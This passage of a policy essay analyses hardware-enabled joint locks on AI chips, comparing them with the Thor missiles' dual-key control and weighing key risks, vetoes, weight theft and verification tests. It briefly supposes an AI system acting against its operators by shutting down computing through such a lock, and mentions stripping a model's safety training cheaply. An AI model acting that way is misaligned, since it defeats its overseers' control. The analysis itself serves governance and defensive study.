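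Some of the machines for this last project exist. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany with 24,000 AI chips, is running, and the European Union plans five much larger centres by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading AI cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, which is a strong reason to share the cost. But sharing the cost would not create a lock, because even if members could vote on what to train, the country hosting the chips would still have physical control of them.

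### Objections to a built-in lock

A lock that can disable AI chips is an attractive target. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, might use it to shut down computing that people depend on. Someone who stole the signing keys could unlock every chip that relied on them, and someone who destroyed the keys could disable those chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups of the keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can sign.

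Requiring two governments to sign protects against theft but makes loss more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year each government has a 1 per cent chance of having its key stolen and a separate 1 per cent chance of losing it for good. A thief needs both keys, so if the two thefts are independent, the chance of both succeeding is 1 in 10,000. But losing either key is enough to disable the chips, and the chance of that is about 2 per cent, twice the risk with a single key. Backups reduce the risk of loss but create more copies that could be stolen.

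Joint approval could also become a form of surveillance, because a government would need to know something about a training run to approve it sensibly, and the details may be commercial or military secrets. Even Petrie's simple blocks would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data per request, which could worry the operator of a data centre kept offline for security. Cryptography offers a partial solution, since a guarantee processor could certify that a model had used less than a certain amount of computing without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

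*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also replies that a chip's user would always know what was being verified and could refuse. This answer works for a system that only checks claims. But under a joint lock, a user who refused might get no licence, so a government could demand more and more information as a condition of signing.

The veto may be the hardest part to defend. Sastry and colleagues observe that multiparty control would stop any one party from acting alone, but would also give each party great power over useful work. A government could hold up a rival's medical research to win a trade dispute. How serious this is depends on what happens when the parties disagree. In flexHEG's basic arrangement, every approver must sign a new rule, so new restrictions go only as far as the least cautious state will accept. If every approver must instead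 sign each job, the most cautious state, or the one that gains most from delay, sets the limit on what can run.

Under the flexHEG plan, a majority of approvers could extend the existing rules, as a safeguard against one state holding the others hostage. With only two governments, a majority means both, so either could block an extension. They would then have to rely on the basic rules that permit small clusters and approved models whatever happens. If somebody found a loophole in those rules, it would be hard to force users to install a correction.

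In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that anyone could have absolute control over AI development, and notes that people with very different views think nobody should. He estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. A lock on the largest clusters might therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the frontier, and that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the scheme by producing unlocked ones.

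A state's incentive to leave the agreement depends partly on how big a head start it would gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that two rivals could keep to an agreement if each valued winning the race at about 1.5 times the existing balance of power, the first to break away had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, and the race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A simplified calculation puts these numbers close to the borderline. If staying in the agreement is worth 1, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing, breaking away is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. Staying would be the better choice if the risk of catastrophe were slightly greater or the head start slightly smaller.

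A built-in lock could make that head start larger. One state might secretly bypass the lock on its own chips, then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw or unlock the other state's chips. Its rival would have to break the locks on its own chips before it could catch up. If the two states had agreed only to verify each other's computing, the rival could respond as soon as it detected cheating. For this reason, the same work concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one that relied on the chips to enforce it.

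## Where the comparison between Thor and AI compute holds and fails

Supporters of a joint lock on AI compute could appeal to Thor with an argument in four steps:

1. Britain and the United States each held something that an armed launch needed.
2. So neither government could use those missiles alone.
3. Two governments can divide control of AI compute in the same way.
4. So a joint lock would stop either government from using frontier AI alone.

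This comparison with Thor is a reconstruction, because writers on compute have mostly cited other nuclear precedents. Sastry and colleagues point to the permissive action link, and Ansari compares multiparty control with the two-person rule. Thor is closer to joint government control of compute than either, because its two keyholders answered to different governments.

### What the Thor record can prove

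Each government held something needed for a launch. But Britain had the crews and the sites as well as a key, while the American veto depended largely on one lock and one officer.

It is harder to establish that neither government could have used the missiles alone. Neither ever ordered an armed launch, so nobody had a real order to block by withholding a key, and nobody is known to have tried to fire an armed missile without one. Neither government seems to have wanted to fire, so we would expect four years without a launch whether or not the veto worked. American bombers in Britain were covered by a promise instead of a British key, and no President sent them on a nuclear strike over a Prime Minister's objection either. We therefore can't tell from the record whether a key restrained anyone better than a promise did.

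The better evidence is how the crews and equipment worked, and it supports the British veto more strongly than the American one. But it does not show whether either government would have dared to refuse.

Two governments could test a compute lock much more thoroughly than anyone could test Thor's dual-key system. They could let the licences for some chips lapse on an agreed day and see whether the chips stopped, or pay engineers to try to break the lock. Nobody could have tested Thor all the way from a real order to an explosion, but an operator can switch a chip back on the day after a test.

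### What each government would hold

Cryptography can divide authority more evenly than the Thor keys did. If a chip needs a signature from each government, their keys have exactly the same power. But equal keys do not give the governments equal control over the chips themselves.

A Thor launch needed a trained crew and a warhead, whatever the two governments had agreed. An AI chip needs electricity, cooling and maintenance, but it needs a foreign government's signature only if it is designed to require one. If the host country gets around that requirement, its partner has nothing left to withhold, much like the American officer at a Thor site once the warhead was on the missile.

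The technology is also some way off. Ansari rates multiparty control "speculative", the lowest of his four grades, because no prototype exists. Engineers have not yet shown that governments can share control of compute as they shared control of Thor.

Thor's keys locked a finished weapon, but even a perfect lock on AI chips would be more like a lock on a weapons factory. Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, and they point out that a chip is more like the centrifuge that does the enriching than like the uranium. A lock on chips would control the finished model only if the model could not run on chips without the lock.

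### A launch and a training run

The two leaders might have had only minutes to agree on a Thor launch, and nobody could have undone it after ignition. A large training run lasts for weeks or months. With expiring licences, a partner that regretted its consent could stop the run by refusing the next renewal. It could also approve one week of training at a time and ask for test results before signing again. In this respect a compute lock would be better than Thor's, because the decision would be less rushed and a mistaken approval would do less harm.

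However, stopping a training run would leave the host with a partly trained model, because developers save copies during training. If a partner stopped a 90-day run on day 60, the host could use the saved model as it was or finish training it on other chips.

Continuous use would also make refusal harder to sustain. A Thor deterred attack while it sat on its launcher, so the British veto burdened neither government in peacetime. An idle data centre earns no money, and hospitals or banks may depend on it. The partner would have to defend its refusal for as long as the chips stood idle, which would give the host time to apply pressure or try to defeat the lock. A partner that signed hundreds of routine licences might also stop checking them closely.

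Most AI computing does not need dual-key control. Sastry and colleagues think controls imposed in advance are justified mainly when the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards. A nuclear launch always meets that standard, but most work on AI chips is harmless. Requiring two signatures for every use of a chip would apply a rule made for nuclear weapons to ordinary business.

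Some uses of AI might leave as little time to respond as a missile attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a state that could do catastrophic damage, or gain a decisive advantage, within hours of breaking an agreement. In that case, chips that enforced the rules would be safer than chips that only reported violations. In 2025 the paper judged such a rapid breakout not particularly plausible. If it became plausible, a licence that lasted several days would expire too late to stop it.

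### Warheads and model weights

Each Thor launch would have used up one warhead, so consent to a launch covered one explosion. Consent to a training run might turn out to cover everything that anyone later did with the model. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are easy to copy, and anyone who has them can run the model with the right software and enough chips.

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that a lock on chips does not protect a model's weights once they have been copied elsewhere. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government help companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. A thief could then alter the model cheaply. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat,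 a model whose weights Meta had published.

Petrie and colleagues propose that chips encrypt the weights before releasing them, so that only other approved chips could run the model. They accept that if unencrypted weights got out, people might train them further or combine them with other models. They think such changes would probably add no more capability than a tenfold increase in computing, so governments could allow for them by setting stricter limits on which models may leave the chips.

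Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, proposes dividing a model's encrypted weights among the project's founding members. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Two-thirds of the founding members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the full weights. This is closer to Thor, because each government would hold part of what it wanted to control. But a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, so the members would still have to trust the chips that ran it.

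Copying a model can also help the weaker partner. American law prohibited giving Britain its own Thor warhead, but a leading AI state could let an ally run a protected copy of its model on chips in the ally's country. Petrie and colleagues describe a form of this access that the developer could not revoke. The ally would then have less need for a veto, because the leading state could not keep the model's benefits to itself.

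### Whom the veto restrains

Britain wanted a say over Thor largely to avoid being drawn into a war launched from its own soil. An ally might instead want a veto over AI compute to stop another government from misusing AI at home, for example by monitoring its citizens or staying in power illegally.

Forethought similarly wants to prevent any single country from controlling AI far more capable than people, partly because this could lead to a dictatorship. Its project would have nine founding members, including Britain and the United States. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to seize the centres. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and host half of the data centres.

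Britain hosted the missiles it wanted to restrain, but the other members of this project would want to restrain the United States, which would host half the chips. If American forces took over the data centres in the United States, they could block a stop signal from abroad, so expiring licences would work better there. The data centres in other countries might be the best safeguard, since the United States could not easily run them without the host countries' cooperation.

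A veto over another country's domestic affairs is also harder to justify. Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because many states would not accept anyone having that power over them. British ministers could tell Parliament that their veto protected their own country. A government that shut down an ally's data centres over its treatment of its own citizens would have to defend interfering in the ally's politics, probably on disputed evidence. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the chips cannot verify who really benefits from the computation, so it might not be possible to settle the dispute by checking them.

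In other ways, the partner might find it easier to refuse. It would not be facing an attack and would usually have longer to decide than a Prime Minister with a radar warning. Even a few weeks' delay could give courts, legislators or officials in the host country time to resist. But an ally that relied on the host for its defence might be afraid to refuse, as Britain might have been in 1962.

### How many chips the lock would need to cover

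Suppose a state has 1 million equally fast AI chips and wants to train a model that needs 300,000 of them for 90 days, or 27 million chip-days of work. These numbers are invented. If the partner refuses to sign, the state can move the training run to any chips outside the joint lock.

If at least 300,000 chips are outside the lock, the run can go ahead as planned. With fewer, its length in days is 27 million divided by the number of chips outside the lock, assuming the run's speed is proportional to that number.

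| Chips under the joint lock | Chips outside it | Length of the run after a refusal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 900,000 | 90 days | None |
| 700,000 | 300,000 | 90 days | None |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 135 days | 45 days |
| 900,000 | 100,000 | 270 days | 180 days |
| 990,000 | 10,000 | 2,700 days | About seven years |

The partner's refusal causes no delay until the lock covers more than 70 per cent of the chips. After that, each percentage point of coverage adds more delay than the one before. Withholding the British key would have prevented little because the United States had thousands of other warheads, and a lock on 100,000 chips would have the same weakness. A lock on 900,000 would be much more useful, but it would only delay the run.

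The delay could easily be longer or shorter than in the table. A small cluster might lack the memory to train the model efficiently, and the state would have to take the unlocked chips away from other work. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If they learned to do this run with a third as much, 100,000 chips could finish it in the original 90 days. For this reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise any limit on training.

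Hidden chips could also defeat the lock. If the partner believed the lock covered 90 per cent of the state's chips, but the state had another 200,000 in secret, the state would have 300,000 outside the lock and could finish on time. The hidden chips might not need to be in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, although the largest models are much bigger.

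Any real scheme would begin near the top of the table, because chips already in use would have no lock and replacing them with locked chips would take years.

### Running a model that already exists

A model's owner may need far fewer chips to run it than to train it. Training requires the chips to process an enormous amount of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, while running the model only requires them to process a request and produce an answer.

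Suppose one copy of the model needs eight chips. In a day it uses eight chip-days of computing, less than one three-millionth of what the training run used. A state with 100,000 unlocked chips could run 12,500 copies at once, so it could use the model even if its partner refused.

The refusal would still limit how many copies could run. All 1 million chips could have run 125,000 copies, so a lock on 900,000 of them would cut that number by nine-tenths. This might be enough to stop a government from reading a whole population's messages. It would probably make little difference to one that needed only a few copies, for example to look for flaws in a rival's software.

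Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computing each time it runs, which Ansari lists as a way around limits on training. But each copy then needs more computing, so a lock that also covered running models would have more effect.

### Questions for a joint lock

Two governments could answer the five questions below before relying on a lock. The questions are inferred from Thor and the chip example, except where a named source makes the point.

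1. How much compute is outside the lock? The governments should calculate how long the largest training run they fear would take on all the other chips, including old ones and a plausible number of hidden ones. The lock covers enough only if that is longer than they would need to detect the run and respond.

2. Who controls the site? Britain had the Thor sites, but most advanced AI clusters are in the United States, so an ally with a lock on those chips would have a signature but not the building. As a test, the host's best engineers could try to restart chips with expired licences while the ally's staff were kept out, and both governments could see how long it took.

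3. Can each government check the other's chips for itself? *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which seven rely on on-site inspectors and four on verification built into chips. Ansari considers inspection possible now, but inspectors cannot watch everything all the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a further check, in which chips issue certificates for the work they do. If inspectors know how many chips there are and how long they ran, the operator can account for all the computing only by disclosing every certificate. The host could test these methods by hiding some chips or disguising a training run. The test should also establish whether the inspectors' findings reach the leaders, since news of the Thor alert in 1962 may never have reached Kennedy.

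4. What happens in an emergency? Ansari lists a signatory who does not respond among the unsolved problems of multiparty control. Unlike the released parts of the Murphy–Dean report, a compute agreement should say who may sign if the usual official cannot be reached. An unannounced drill at night could measure how long the two governments take to approve urgent work, and how long the chips keep running after one of them decides to stop.

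5. What happens if a government says nothing? With Thor, silence meant no launch, and with expiring rules it would mean that the chips lock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers letting a single government extend the old rules to avoid a general shutdown. But a government could then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own chips. The same work suggests giving governments a full veto over chips used to develop AI, while chips that run existing services fall back on basic rules. Another possibility, which Ansari takes from RAND, is for unlicensed chips to run at 1 per cent of normal speed. In the example with 900,000 locked chips, this would add the equivalent of 9,000 full-speed chips and, if the run could use them, shorten it from 270 days to about 248. The governments could test whichever rule they chose by cutting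 a sample of chips off from both of them and recording what still ran.
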